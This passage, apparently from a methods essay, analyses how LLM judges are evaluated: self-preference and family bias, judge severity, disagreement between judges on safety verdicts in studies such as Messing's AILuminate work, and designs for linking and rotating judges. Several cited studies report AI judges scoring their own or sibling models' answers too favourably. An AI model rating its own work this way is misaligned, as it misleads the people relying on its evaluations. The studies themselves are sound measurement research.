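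Psychologists face the same problem with groups whose members rate each other. In 1984, David Kenny and Lawrence La Voie set out the social relations model, which divides each rating into the group's average, a perceiver effect, a target effect and a relationship effect. The perceiver effect is how favourably a member rates people in general, and corresponds to a judge's severity. The target effect is how favourably the group rates that member, and corresponds to a generator's quality. The relationship effect is what remains, and corresponds to the judge-by-generator interaction.

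Self-ratings usually stay out of the estimation, as in the last column of the table. Leaving them out makes plain averages unfair, because each member then lacks a different rater. The Gemini generator, for example, loses the panel's most lenient judge. The model's formula corrects for this:

target effect = [(n − 1) × R + C − T] / [n × (n − 2)]

Here n is the number of members, R is the total the member received from the others, C is the total it gave to the others, and T is the total of all ratings. For Qwen on MT-Bench, the effect is (4 × 27.63 + 31.76 − 161.59) / 15, or −1.29. The amount by which a self-rating exceeds what the perceiver and target effects predict then measures self-preference.

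The social relations model also estimates reciprocity, which is whether one member's special regard for another is returned. A standard G-study treats the ratings two members give each other as unrelated, which may be wrong for models from related families. But the basic social relations model has no slopes, so the Qwen judge's lack of discrimination would also appear as self-preference.

### Holding quality fixed in other ways

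With human scores for every answer, an analyst does not need the panel to estimate quality. Spiliopoulou and colleagues had nine models answer 596 prompts and judge all the answers, while three trained people scored each one on the same criteria. Their regression has this form:

judge's score = intercept + slope × human score + self-preference + family preference

Each judge has its own intercept and slope, so a judge doesn't look biased just because it scores harshly or responds weakly to differences in quality. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and GPT and Claude judges favoured answers from other models in their families. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than their quality warranted. The effects were small, comparable to a gap of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but most average scores were between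 0.90 and 1.

The human scores are the weak point. Annotators agreed little (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.28), partly because nearly all the scores were high. Errors in these scores flatten the estimated slope, so the regression removes too little of the quality difference, and the remainder can look like self-preference in a strong model. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that noisy ratings can inflate their estimates, but they found similar patterns when they replaced the human scores with scores from LLMs outside the family being tested.

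Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested judges on criteria that a computer can check, such as "no commas" instructions and unit tests for code. They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly passed it. The ratio of a judge's error rate on its own answers to its error rate on answers from unrelated model families is 1 when there is no self-preference.

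On the instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two were clearly above it. On the code, GPT-5's ratio was 20. A ratio that high is possible only if GPT-5 wrongly passed at most 5% of other families' failures, since its rate for its own failures cannot exceed 100%. The ratio may also be high because a strong model's few coding mistakes are harder to spot. But when Pombal and colleagues grouped problems by how hard the answers were to judge, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. The easiest group contained no GPT-5 cases.

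They also used HealthBench, a medical benchmark with 5,000 conversations and criteria written by people. It has no checkable answers, so they used a majority vote of five LLM judges as the reference. After subtracting each judge's average error, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high on a 100-point scale, and the small Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points too high. Part of Gemma's figure probably reflects poor discrimination. Six other judges also scored Gemma 3 4B too high, by 3 to 5 points, and GPT-5 too low, by 3 to 8 points. The two Llama judges were less likely to wrongly pass their own failures than those of other families, with ratios of 0.71 and 0.80.

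A judge may also prefer its own wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one. If it guesses, it will choose its own answer about half the time, and a simple count will record those choices as self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by replacing the judge's losing answer with another model's losing answer to the same question. Only the extra support the judge gives its own answer, compared with the replacement, counts as self-preference.

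In repeats of four earlier experiments, covering 37,448 pairs, the replacement removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The remaining 10.4% is an average over very different judges. Gemma 2 9B preferred its own inferior answers to general instructions 44% of the time, compared with about 21% for other models' inferior answers. GPT-4 was biased against itself on news summaries, preferring its own inferior summaries 49% of the time and other models' about 67% of the time, although this result rests on 59 examples. Larger models tended to keep more of their measured self-preference after the replacement.

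This control may remove too much or too little, because two answers that both lose to a third may still differ in quality. If the replacement answer comes from a sibling of the judge model, the control also subtracts any preference the judge has for its own family. On subjective tasks, other LLMs decided which answer was worse.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compares different judges' rankings of the same answers, as Awuni and colleagues did. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). The difference was 1.27 places for answers from either model in the judge's family, but this average includes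 the judge's own answers, so it does not show a separate preference for the other model in the family.

The largest effect was for GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave its own answers an average rank of 1.7, while the other judges gave them 4.7. Showing the judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the overall effect. In simulated consultations with patients, the effect was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

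The same judges' scores often gave a different result from their ranks. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did but scored them 0.75 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5. Severity can explain this contradiction. Comparing raw scores between judges leaves in the severity term j, so a strict judge can appear biased against itself. Ranks remove j because every judge's ranks have the same average.

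Using ranks does not correct for imprecise judges. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average, which would look like self-preference if its answers were weak and self-criticism if they were strong. The other judges placed the two Qwen models' answers near seventh place, so the Qwen judges' small preferences, 0.73 and 0.32 places, could come from imprecise ranking. Imprecision cannot explain the result for Terra, because the other judges ranked its answers better than 4.5. The physicians' review of the answers is incomplete, so it is not yet known whose rankings are closer to clinical opinion.

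*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct for differences in spread as well as severity. Twelve models that accept images captioned 4,500 pictures, then scored their own and each other's captions. The researchers standardized the scores within each judge and then within each generator. All 12 models favoured their own captions, and some related models, such as those in the LLaVA family, favoured each other. The largest self-preference was 3.02 standard deviations, which measures how unusual the judge's score was rather than how many points it added. Standardizing also magnifies the differences between scores from a judge whose scores barely vary, so they look as large as other judges' differences.

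These studies do not support a single bias figure for each family, because self-preference depends as much on the task and the comparison as on the judge's developer. GPT judges favoured themselves in comparisons using human scores, code tests and medical rankings, but not on MindEval or in the news summaries. Llama judges usually showed little or negative self-preference, yet Llama 4 Maverick was 34% more likely to wrongly pass its own failed code than failed code from unrelated families.

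### Small in variance but large in a close ranking

Anand found that self-preference explained only 0.8% to 4.8% of the judge-by-generator variance. This share can be small even when a judge moves its own answers up three places, because it averages over every combination of judge and generator, and only a few of these pair a judge with its own model. If a fraction p of the scores receives a bonus b, the bonus adds p(1 − p)b² to the variance.

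Anand tested 14 models, so suppose that one in 14 of a judge's scores is for its own model. On MT-Bench, the published results for all nine judges imply a judge-by-generator variance of about 0.029. Shares of 0.8% and 4.8% of that variance would then correspond to bonuses of about 0.06 and 0.15 points on the scale from 0 to 5. Neighbouring systems in the top ten were 0.010 to 0.013 points apart on average, so with a single judge the bonus would be several times the gap. Averaged over nine judges, only one of which gives the bonus, it would still be 0.007 to 0.016 points.

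In the matrix from Zhu and colleagues, the share depends on the analysis. With only quality and severity removed, the five cells in which models judge themselves contain 39% of the interaction sum of squares. Fitting slopes reduces this to 3% of the original total, within the range Anand reports.

The same reasoning makes the pairwise results look less contradictory. In Anand's pairwise test, the judge-by-generator variance was 0.0011, compared with 0.0801 between systems. The square root of 0.0011 is 0.033, so a typical judge's win rate for a system still differed from what the main effects predict by about 3 percentage points. Awuni and colleagues found four family lifts, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 points. On AlpacaEval 2, a leaderboard based on win rates, the median gap between neighbours in the top ten was 1.09 points. Its win rates are not directly comparable with those in the two studies,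 but the effects they found are large enough relative to that gap to matter.

A family bonus always helps the same generator, while random disagreement between judges can help either. The relevant figure for a claim that one company's model is safer than a competitor's is therefore the bonus in those two models' scores on the safety task, rather than self-preference's share of the variance across the whole panel.

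## Disagreement over items in safety classification

Most answers in a typical safety evaluation are plainly safe, and the judges agree about them. They disagree about a small number of borderline answers, and these can determine the result of a comparison between two good generators.

An item can affect the verdicts in three ways. First, it may be difficult for every generator. All generators may fail more often when a novelist asks how a character could poison someone without being caught than when a user simply asks for a poison. Second, with generator-by-item interaction, the difficulty depends on the generator. Alder might refuse the novelist but tell a parent to give a child a dangerous dose of a painkiller, while Birch does the opposite. Third, with item-by-judge interaction, the difficulty depends on the judge. Two judges who agree completely about the poison answers may disagree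 when both generators tell a user to put all their savings in one fund and add a disclaimer. One judge passes the answers because of the disclaimer, and the other fails them because it classifies any personal financial advice from a chatbot as unacceptable.

In a crossed design, the disagreement about financial advice affects both generators equally and so cancels out of the comparison, but disagreement about one generator's particular answer does not. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested 11 models from five families as safety judges and found that superficial features of an answer, such as an apologetic tone, changed their verdicts. Some judges preferred a feature that others disliked. If one generator apologizes in most of its answers, these disagreements add up to a judge-by-generator interaction, which adding more items will not remove.

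### Messing's study of AILuminate

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured such disagreements on 36 public prompts from AILuminate, three for each of 12 kinds of hazard. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1 answered the prompts, giving 141 prompt-response pairs after Messing dropped three refusals. The judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, rather than AILuminate's own evaluator models. Each judge classified every pair as safe or unsafe eight times for each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures (settings for how random a model's output is). This produced 50,760 verdicts, of which 94% were "safe".

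Item-by-judge interaction accounts for 44% of the variance of a single verdict. Its share of the variance of the overall safe rate is much smaller, because it averages out over 141 items and three judges. Differences in the judges' overall strictness average out over only three judges, so their share grows. The shares in the table are Messing's published figures, except the 1% for wording-by-judge interaction, which was calculated from them.

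| Source | Share for one verdict | Averages out over | Share for the overall safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge strictness | 0.8% | 3 judges | 43.8% |
| Item, within a hazard category | 18% | 141 items | 20.8% |
| Item-by-judge | 44% | 423 item-judge pairs | 16.7% |
| Wording-by-judge | 1% | 15 wording-judge pairs | 12.4% |
| Differences between runs | 21% | 50,760 verdicts | under 0.5% |

Both figures are near 44% by coincidence. The first shows that judges disagree about which answers are safe, and the second shows that the overall safe rate depends on which judges the study happened to use. A comparison of two generators mostly avoids this second problem if the same panel judges both.

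Messing projects that using three judges instead of one lowers the standard error of the overall safe rate by 38%. Using three judges and three wordings, with one run each, lowers it by 49% but costs nine times as much as the simplest design. The design with five wordings and eight runs costs 120 times as much as the simplest one but lowers the error by only another 5%. A study with fewer items and more judges would have a 9% lower standard error than the simplest design at the same cost.

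The supplement also projects that doubling the items would reduce the variance by 38.7% and keeping only one judge would increase it by 106%. These figures seem to leave out differences in the judges' overall strictness. With those differences included, the published shares imply that doubling the items would reduce the variance by about 22% and keeping one judge would increase it by about 146%. Doubling the panel to six judges would reduce the variance by about 36% if the new judges differed from one another as much as the first three, but three judges provide little evidence for that assumption.

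Temperature had almost no effect, and wording had almost none on average across the judges. The 12.4% for wording-by-judge interaction means that a new wording made some judges stricter relative to others. Wording can have a large effect on a single judge. When Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave Claude Sonnet 12 versions of its instructions on the HarmBench benchmark, the measured rate of harmful answers moved by up to 24.2 percentage points. Zhang's versions included "atomic" and "holistic" instructions, whereas Messing kept the task and answer format the same. Messing notes that varying the format too would produce a larger effect.

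### Intervals that are too narrow

The usual confidence interval for a safe rate accounts only for variation between items. Messing calculated this naive interval for each of the 45 combinations of judge, wording and temperature, and checked whether it contained the average safe rate across all 45. It did in 80% of cases instead of the intended 95%. Intervals that also accounted for variation between judges and wordings contained the average in 93% of cases. The naive standard errors were on average 43% smaller than those for the wider intervals.

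The 45 combinations involve only three judges, so one unusual judge could account for most of the misses. Because the target was the panel's average rather than human verdicts, the test shows how poorly a single judge represents the panel, but not whether the panel is right.

Naive intervals become less reliable as items are added. In Messing's data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two answers, naive intervals had about the intended coverage with 100 comparisons but only 79% with 2,000, because they had narrowed around the average of a single judge with a single wording.

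### Why 44% becomes 87%

The 44% item-by-judge share comes from a linear model, which treats each verdict as 0 or 1 and measures differences in percentage points. When Messing fitted a model on the logit scale, the share rose to 87%.

This is partly because the logit scale stretches differences near 100%. Two judges who pass an answer 89.9% and 99.9% of the time are 4.7 logits apart, while judges at 45% and 55% are only 0.4 logits apart, even though both gaps are 10 percentage points. Because 94% of verdicts are "safe", many disagreements are near the top of the scale.

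The noise in single verdicts also becomes a smaller share of the total variance. A logit model fixes this noise at π²/3, or about 3.3, the variance of the logistic distribution. In Messing's results it makes up 1.8% of the total, so the total must be about 183 and the item-by-judge variance, which is 87% of it, about 159. The corresponding standard deviation is 12.6 logits, which means odds of roughly 300,000 to 1. No study could measure such odds with 120 verdicts per judge and item. The estimate is so large because each judge nearly always repeats its verdict on a given answer, even when the other judges disagree. The 87% is good evidence of this consistency, but its exact value depends on the model's assumption that the effects are normally distributed.

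Both percentages depend on the benchmark and the scoring method, so neither describes LLM judges in general. The variance of a yes-or-no verdict is highest, at 0.25, when half the answers are safe, and is only 0.055 at Messing's safe rate. A benchmark with harder prompts would therefore have a different total variance. When the same three judges assessed political ideology in LLM answers, item-by-judge interaction accounted for 12.8% of the variance with ratings from 1 to 5 and 29.7% with pairwise comparisons.

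The share can change even when the benchmark and the judges stay the same. To test whether the disagreement arose because the three judges differed in ability, Messing had three panels score 24 AILuminate items, with 3,240 verdicts per panel:

| Panel | Item-by-judge share | Item share, within a category |
|---|---|---|
| Original three judges | 23.8% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.6% | 17.2% |
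| GPT-oss-120b, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek v3.2 | 28.3% | 46.9% |

The original judges' share was 44% on 141 items but 23.8% on these 24. Messing concludes that frontier judges disagree more about which answers are safe, and that differences in ability do not explain the disagreement. The second conclusion is plausible because the frontier judges are all strong models, but the first needs more data. If 6% of answers are unsafe, 24 items would include only one or two unsafe answers, so a few contested answers could produce the whole difference between panels.

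### Advice in regulated domains

Judges disagree much more about some kinds of harm than others. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) compared six judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. One group of 300 queries contained requests for advice in regulated fields, such as finance, or for automated decisions, such as whom to hire. Another 56 concerned violence, self-harm, crime and other overt dangers. GPT-4o mini responded to every query, and each judge answered six yes-or-no questions about each response.

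The table shows agreement among the judges on the English answers. Each cell gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when judges agree only as often as chance would predict, followed by raw agreement as a percentage.

| Question | Advice and automated decisions | Violence and other overt harm |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer safe? | −0.04 (74%) | 0.60 (92%) |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 (90%) | 0.78 (90%) |
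| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 (82%) | 0.52 (81%) |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 (77%) | 0.52 (77%) |

On helpfulness, the judges agreed 90% of the time in both groups, but alpha was 0.19 in one and 0.78 in the other. Like the variance shares, alpha depends on how often each verdict occurs. If nearly every answer gets a "yes", judges will agree most of the time by chance, so a high percentage of agreement is weak evidence of reliability.

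Alpha can be near zero even when judges differ only in overall strictness. If five judges call every answer safe and a sixth calls every answer unsafe, raw agreement is 67% but alpha is −0.2. Similarly, Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give it, while the other judges were far more lenient. On overt harm, its verdicts were close to theirs. This item-by-judge interaction affects a whole category, so a judge's measured strictness depends on how many finance questions the benchmark contains.

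The judges were also inconsistent about missing warnings. In one case, Gemini passed an English answer without a disclaimer but failed the Hindi translation for lacking one. GPT-4o mini rated every answer to the advice queries safe in all six languages tested. It had written those answers itself, but the study used no other generator, so the results cannot distinguish self-preference from general leniency.

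A judge that gives the same verdicts on every run may still disagree with other judges. In Messing's data, verdicts on specialized advice were among the most stable, with a residual variance of 0.001, compared with 0.033 for sex crimes. More runs would do little to resolve a dispute over whether chatbots should give financial advice. The evaluators have to settle it in the rubric or report the judges' results separately. They can also use disagreement to decide which answers people should check. In a separate test on propaganda, Messing found that LLM judges matched the majority of nine human coders on all of the items the judges disagreed about least, but on only 55% of those the judges disagreed about most.

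### When the item includes the answer

Messing's results provide little evidence about whether one generator is safer than another, because an "item" in the study is a prompt together with one generator's answer. In the notation of a full G-study, the item component combines generator quality (g), prompt difficulty (i) and their interaction (gi). The item-by-judge component combines a judge's strictness on a prompt (ij), its extra credit for a generator (gj) and its reaction to one answer (gij). Anand objects that such an analysis assesses the quality of annotations, not whether a benchmark ranks systems correctly.

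Same-family preference could therefore be part of the 44%. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged answers from Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-4o judged answers from GPT-5.1. If either judge was more likely to pass borderline answers from its own model family, the analysis would count this as disagreement over items. Messing acknowledges that the model doesn't include interactions between judges and generators.

Even a weak preference among judges for particular generators could add substantial error to a comparison. The published figures imply an item-by-judge variance of about 0.025 for a single verdict. If all of it came from reactions to particular answers, a one-judge comparison on 1,000 prompts would have a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. If just 5% of it came from stable preferences for particular generators, that part would produce a standard error of 5 points, however many prompts the study used.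 Messing's data could be used to estimate the variance from these preferences, since every judge scored all four generators, but with only three judges the estimate would have just six degrees of freedom.

Three other safety studies have designs better suited to comparing generators. DistressBench crosses generators, conversations, judges and repetitions, so its scores could support the full decomposition, except that its repetitions do not separate the generator's randomness from the judge's. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) takes 13 open models' responses to the prompts of five safety benchmarks and scores them all with each benchmark's scorer. This separates the effect of the prompts from that of the scoring, but each scorer combines a judge model with its own rubric, so a difference between scorers could come from the judge or the rubric.

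Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, estimated the effects of generators and judges directly. Their generators were Qwen 3.5 models of three sizes, each in an ordinary version and one with refusals removed. An "auditor" model played the user in eight Norwegian scenarios about safety and law, and a judge scored the conversations on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. They ran ten repetitions of every combination in which the auditor and judge were at least as large as the generator.

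Gautam and colleagues found that generators had the largest effect, with a partial eta-squared of 0.52, compared with 0.28 for auditors and 0.25 for judges. This statistic divides the variation due to one factor by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation, so the three values can add up to more than 1. In a balanced design, they would correspond to about 39%, 14% and 12% of the total variation, with 36% unexplained. The results were similar when Gautam and colleagues analysed the ordinary and altered versions separately.

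The unexplained part includes any judge-by-generator interaction, because the statistical model has only main effects. The study cannot estimate an item component because it kept the eight scenarios fixed. It also could not detect same-family preference, since all the generators and judges in this analysis were Qwen models. Runs mattered much more than in Messing's study. For the ordinary models, the score from one run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points. Each run produced a new conversation as well as a new verdict, and each score averaged only eight scenarios.

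### When failures are rare

Suppose the Alder generator answers 96% of all relevant prompts safely and the Birch generator 94%. The gap is only 2 points, but Birch fails 50% more often. If each generator answers its own random sample of n prompts and the judge makes no mistakes, the standard error of the difference is:

√[(0.96 × 0.04 + 0.94 × 0.06) / n]

With 141 prompts each, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points, larger than the gap itself. Alder would fail about six times and Birch eight or nine times, and in about one study out of four Alder would fail at least as often as Birch. With 1,000 prompts each, the standard error is about 1.0 point, and a study would detect the gap only slightly more than half the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 1,860 prompts per generator.

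Using the same prompts for both generators helps if they tend to fail on the same ones. With 141 prompts, the standard error is 2.6 points if their failures are unrelated, but falls to 1.2 if Birch fails on every prompt that Alder fails on. The benefit therefore depends on how much generator-by-item interaction there is. The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent, which variants of the same prompt are not. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' 300 advice queries, for instance, came from 50 originals.

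Disagreement between judges adds to this error. Messing's figures imply that the three judges' overall safe rates have a standard deviation of about 2 points. If a different judge scored each generator, that alone would give the difference between generators a standard error of about 3 points, regardless of the number of prompts. Even if the same judge scored both, the gap would almost disappear if that judge wrongly failed 2% of Alder's safe answers and none of Birch's.

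Judges can also miss severe failures. In Gautam and colleagues' study, the smallest judge gave a "low" or "pass" rating to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 had rated critical or high in severity. The two largest Qwen judges did so in about 10% of these cases, and GPT-5 did so in 4% when it judged a second time. A high safe rate from a weak judge may therefore mean only that the judge overlooked failures.

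Messing recommends pairwise comparison when failures are rare. In a simulation of pass-or-fail verdicts, the rank correlation between estimated and true quality fell from 0.60 to 0.06 as the share of the less common verdict fell from 50% to 0.05%. With pairwise comparisons, the correlation was still about 0.73 at the lowest share. But a judge gets credit in the simulation for correctly ordering any two answers, even if both are harmless. A generator could win most such comparisons because its safe answers are slightly better, yet produce dangerous answers more often than other generators.

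## Assigning judges to answers

The simplest way to divide the judging is to let each company's judge score its own generator, which gave Alder 8 and Birch 6 in the invented example. These scores do not show which generator is better. Alder could be 2 points better if the judges are equally strict, equally good if its judge is 2 points more generous, or 1 point worse if its judge is 3 points more generous. The example was constructed using the last case. Scoring more items does not help, because adding the same number to a generator's quality and its judge's severity leaves every predicted score unchanged.

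*Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram et al., 2026) includes some scores of this kind. Twelve LLMs answered 264 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark with known correct answers, and then scored their own and each other's answers. Each model's self-score therefore came from a different judge. Across the 12 models, self-scores correlated with accuracy at 0.54, while the average scores from the other 11 models correlated at 0.90. Differences in severity can't explain the whole gap, because self-preference also affects self-scores and an average of 11 judges' scores is less noisy than a single judge's score.

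### Linking judges that score different generators

Two judges can be compared when they score the same answers, and two generators can be compared when the same judge scores both. These links can be indirect. In the Council of Europe chapter on Rasch measurement, an example with four raters and ten examinees needs only 13 of the 40 possible pairings if all four raters score one examinee in common. If Raters 1 and 2 share one group of examinees and Raters 3 and 4 share another, the study has more ratings, but nothing connects the two groups.

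In the chapter's data from the German examination, one rater connected the panel by also marking two of the essays marked by each of the other 17 raters. Without that rater, the others would split into unconnected groups of seven, eight and two.

Rasch software still produces estimates for disconnected data. According to Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, the output is one of infinitely many solutions that fit equally well. Comparisons within a connected group remain valid. In the manual's example, two students in the same group have abilities of 0.09 and −2.25 logits, so the first is 2.34 logits more able. A student in another group has an estimate of −0.45, but the 0.54-logit difference between this student and the first is meaningless. Standard errors and fit statistics are the same whether or not the groups are connected, so they can't be used to detect the problem, but the software lists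 the groups it finds.

An analyst who discovers the problem after data collection has to add an assumption. For students who took different tasks, Winsteps suggests assuming either that the tasks are equally difficult or that the groups of students are equally able on average. The second assumption is reasonable if students were assigned to tasks at random. Neither works when each judge has scored only its own company's generator, because the analyst would have to assume either that the judges are equally strict or that the generators are equally good, which is what the study is supposed to test.

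It is better for the judges to score some of the same answers, called a linking set. In *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023) recommend having all raters score the same linking set if most examinees can have only one rating. Standard errors were even smaller when two raters scored every examinee. In the simulations in *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit* (Wind and Jones, 2018), a smaller linking set affected the estimates for raters more than those for examinees or tasks, although all were fairly robust.

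For safety verdicts, the linking set needs borderline answers, because a set in which every judge passes every answer can't show which judge is stricter. In Winsteps, two judges are directly linked if each sometimes gives the higher score, or if both use the same middle category.

Safety raters can differ so much in severity that these links are essential. In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues analysed five people's ratings of 100 chatbot conversations. The raters' severities spanned 2.49 logits, so the odds of a higher harm rating differed by a factor of about 12 between the most lenient and most severe raters. Because all five rated every conversation, the analysis could attribute this difference to the raters. If each had rated a different chatbot, it would have looked like a difference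 in the chatbots' safety.

A connected design gives a unique estimate, but that estimate can still be wrong. Suppose the Alder and Birch judges each score their own generator's answers, and the Birch judge also scores Alder's answers to link the two judges. The Birch judge gives Birch 6 and Alder 5, so Birch is correctly ahead by 1 point. If the Alder judge provides the link instead, by scoring Birch's answers, it gives Alder 8 and Birch 7, so Alder is ahead by 1 point. The additive model has no term for the bonus a judge gives its own family, so it counts the bonus as quality or severity. Having both judges score answers from a third family would give a better estimate of the difference in their severity, but their scores for their own generators would still include any bonus.

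A sparse design also makes such bias harder to find. *Does Sparseness Matter?* (Wind, Jones and Grajeda, 2023) found in simulations that the many-facet Rasch model revealed rater bias in sparse data more readily than generalizability theory did.

### Crossing, random assignment and rotation

Full crossing connects all the judges and answers, but with five judges it needs five judge calls for every answer. Zhu and colleagues compared three ways of allocating the same number of calls when evaluating one generator. Suppose the panel has K judges and each item gets B judge calls. In full crossing, all K judges score each answer, so the generator writes only B/K answers to each item. In the other two designs, the generator writes B answers to each item and one judge scores each answer. Random assignment chooses that judge at random, while rotation, which they call CyclicJudge, has the judges take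 turns.

For a fixed set of items, the variance of the generator's average score around the panel's average is:

- full crossing: [K × σ²(answer) + σ²(rest)] / (n × B)
- random assignment: [σ²(answer) + σ²(judge) + σ²(rest)] / (n × B)
- rotation: [σ²(answer) + σ²(rest)] / (n × B)

Here σ²(answer) is the variance between the generator's repeated answers to an item. The variance between the judges' average scores for this generator is σ²(judge), which combines severity with judge-by-generator interaction. The remaining interactions and noise make up σ²(rest).

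Full crossing has no judge term because the judges' deviations from their own average sum to zero. But it covers fewer answers, so the answer variance is multiplied by K. Random assignment covers more answers but may send a generator's answers to lenient or strict judges too often. With 80 questions and one call for each, a particular judge would score 16 answers on average, and between about 9 and 23 in 95% of draws. Rotation uses every judge equally often and covers as many answers as possible.

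For the Qwen generator on MT-Bench, the variances are 0.266 for answers, 0.947 for judges and 1.486 for the rest. With 80 questions and five calls per question, the formulas give a variance of 0.0070 for full crossing, 0.0067 for random assignment and 0.0044 for rotation. These differences are small compared with the 0.019 that variation between questions would add to each if the 80 questions were a sample from a larger set. If one randomly chosen judge scored everything, the variance would be about 0.95, because the whole judge term would remain.

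Zhu and colleagues also tested how often each method reproduced the ranking from the full panel. They drew 5,000 resamples of the MT-Bench data for each method:

| Assignment | Different top model, 5 calls per question | Different top model, 50 calls per question | Rank correlation (Kendall's tau), 5 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 51% | about 50% | 0.66 |
| Random judge for each answer | 33% | 7% | 0.92 |
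| Full crossing | 27% | 2.5% | 0.94 |
| Rotation | 20% | 0.2% | 0.96 |

Calling a single judge more times does not help because its preferences stay the same. The figure of about 50% follows from the matrix. The Llama and GPT judges rank a generator other than Gemini first, and the Qwen judge gives Gemini and Qwen the same score of 8.02, so chance determines which comes first. Counting the tie as half, 2.5 of the five judges, or 50%, rank another generator first.

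These percentages overstate how much the choice of assignment matters. Gemini leads GPT by only 0.03 points in the panel's ranking, so most rankings that put another model first reverse a near tie. On MindEval, where the leader is further ahead, using a single judge changed the top model in 20% of resamples, while the three multi-judge methods never changed it.

The budget also includes only judge calls. With five calls per question, rotation needs five answers from the generator while full crossing needs one, which matters when answers are expensive to generate, like MindEval's ten-turn therapy sessions. If a generator answers each question only once, rotation uses one judge call per answer, and the variance for Qwen on MT-Bench rises to 0.022. Full crossing of the same answers would still give 0.0070, but with five times as many calls.

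### What rotation leaves in the scores

Rotation reproduces the panel's average, including any bias in it, with fewer judgments. Suppose the Alder judge scores both generators on item 1 and the Birch judge scores both on item 2. The Alder generator gets 9 and 4, and the Birch generator gets 8 and 5, so both average 6.5. Full crossing produced the same false tie with twice as many judgments.

If one of K judges adds a bonus of b points to its own generator, that generator's panel average rises by b/K, whether the judges rotate or each score every answer. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the judges share.

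Rotation also cancels only each judge's average deviation from the panel. A judge's extra strictness or leniency on particular topics averages out only gradually, over many items. Zhu and colleagues recommend shuffling the items before assigning judges, because otherwise one judge could receive most of the questions on a topic.

### The same judge for every generator on an item

The formulas above apply to one generator at a time. To compare two generators, it also helps to use a blocked design, in which one judge scores every generator's answer to an item and another judge takes the next item.

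As in a fully crossed design, item difficulty, severity and a judge's strictness on an item cancel when two generators are compared, while the judge-by-generator interaction remains. With I items divided equally among J judges, the relative error variance is:

σ²(δ) = σ²(gi)/I + σ²(gj)/J + [σ²(gij) + σ²(e)]/I

Full crossing with one run would divide the last term by I × J instead of I. The judge-by-generator term is the same in both designs, and on MT-Bench it is the largest. Based on Zhu and colleagues' estimates for single scores, blocking would use one-fifth of the judge calls but raise the five-judge relative error variance from 0.065 to at most about 0.077, and the minimum detectable difference from 0.71 to about 0.77 points. These are new calculations from the published figures, and they leave out variation between questions and answers, which affects both designs equally. The loss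 of precision matters more if the panel is fixed, because the judge-by-generator term no longer counts as error.

If each generator instead had its own rotation, two generators would often have different judges on the same item. Severity would still cancel over the whole set, but the item-by-judge variance, σ²(ij), would add to the error. Blocking removes the part of this variance that comes from the prompts, but not the part that comes from judges' reactions to particular answers. How much it would help with safety data like Messing's therefore depends on how large each part is.

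The best direct evidence for blocking comes from human raters. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) used professional translators' ratings of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translation systems. Three translators rated every system's version of each of 181 documents. The paper simulated smaller studies by sampling from these ratings and measured how often a repeat study matched the direction of every significant difference in the original.

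For English–German, having the same rater score all the translations of a document roughly doubled this rate compared with unrestricted assignment. Giving each rater equal numbers of translations from every system, but of different documents, also helped considerably, though generally less. This balance removes the effect of a rater's overall severity but not the effect of their reaction to a particular document. Standardizing each rater's scores afterwards helped most in studies without blocking, and for English–Chinese it could make up for the lack of blocking. The study measured whether rankings were repeatable and did not test whether they were correct.

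The answers in a block are best given to an LLM judge in separate prompts. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026) had three LLMs accept or reject 30 research proposals, all in one prompt, in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. The other two judges showed similar contrast effects. Overall strictness also varied from one prompt to the next, although the proposals were the same.

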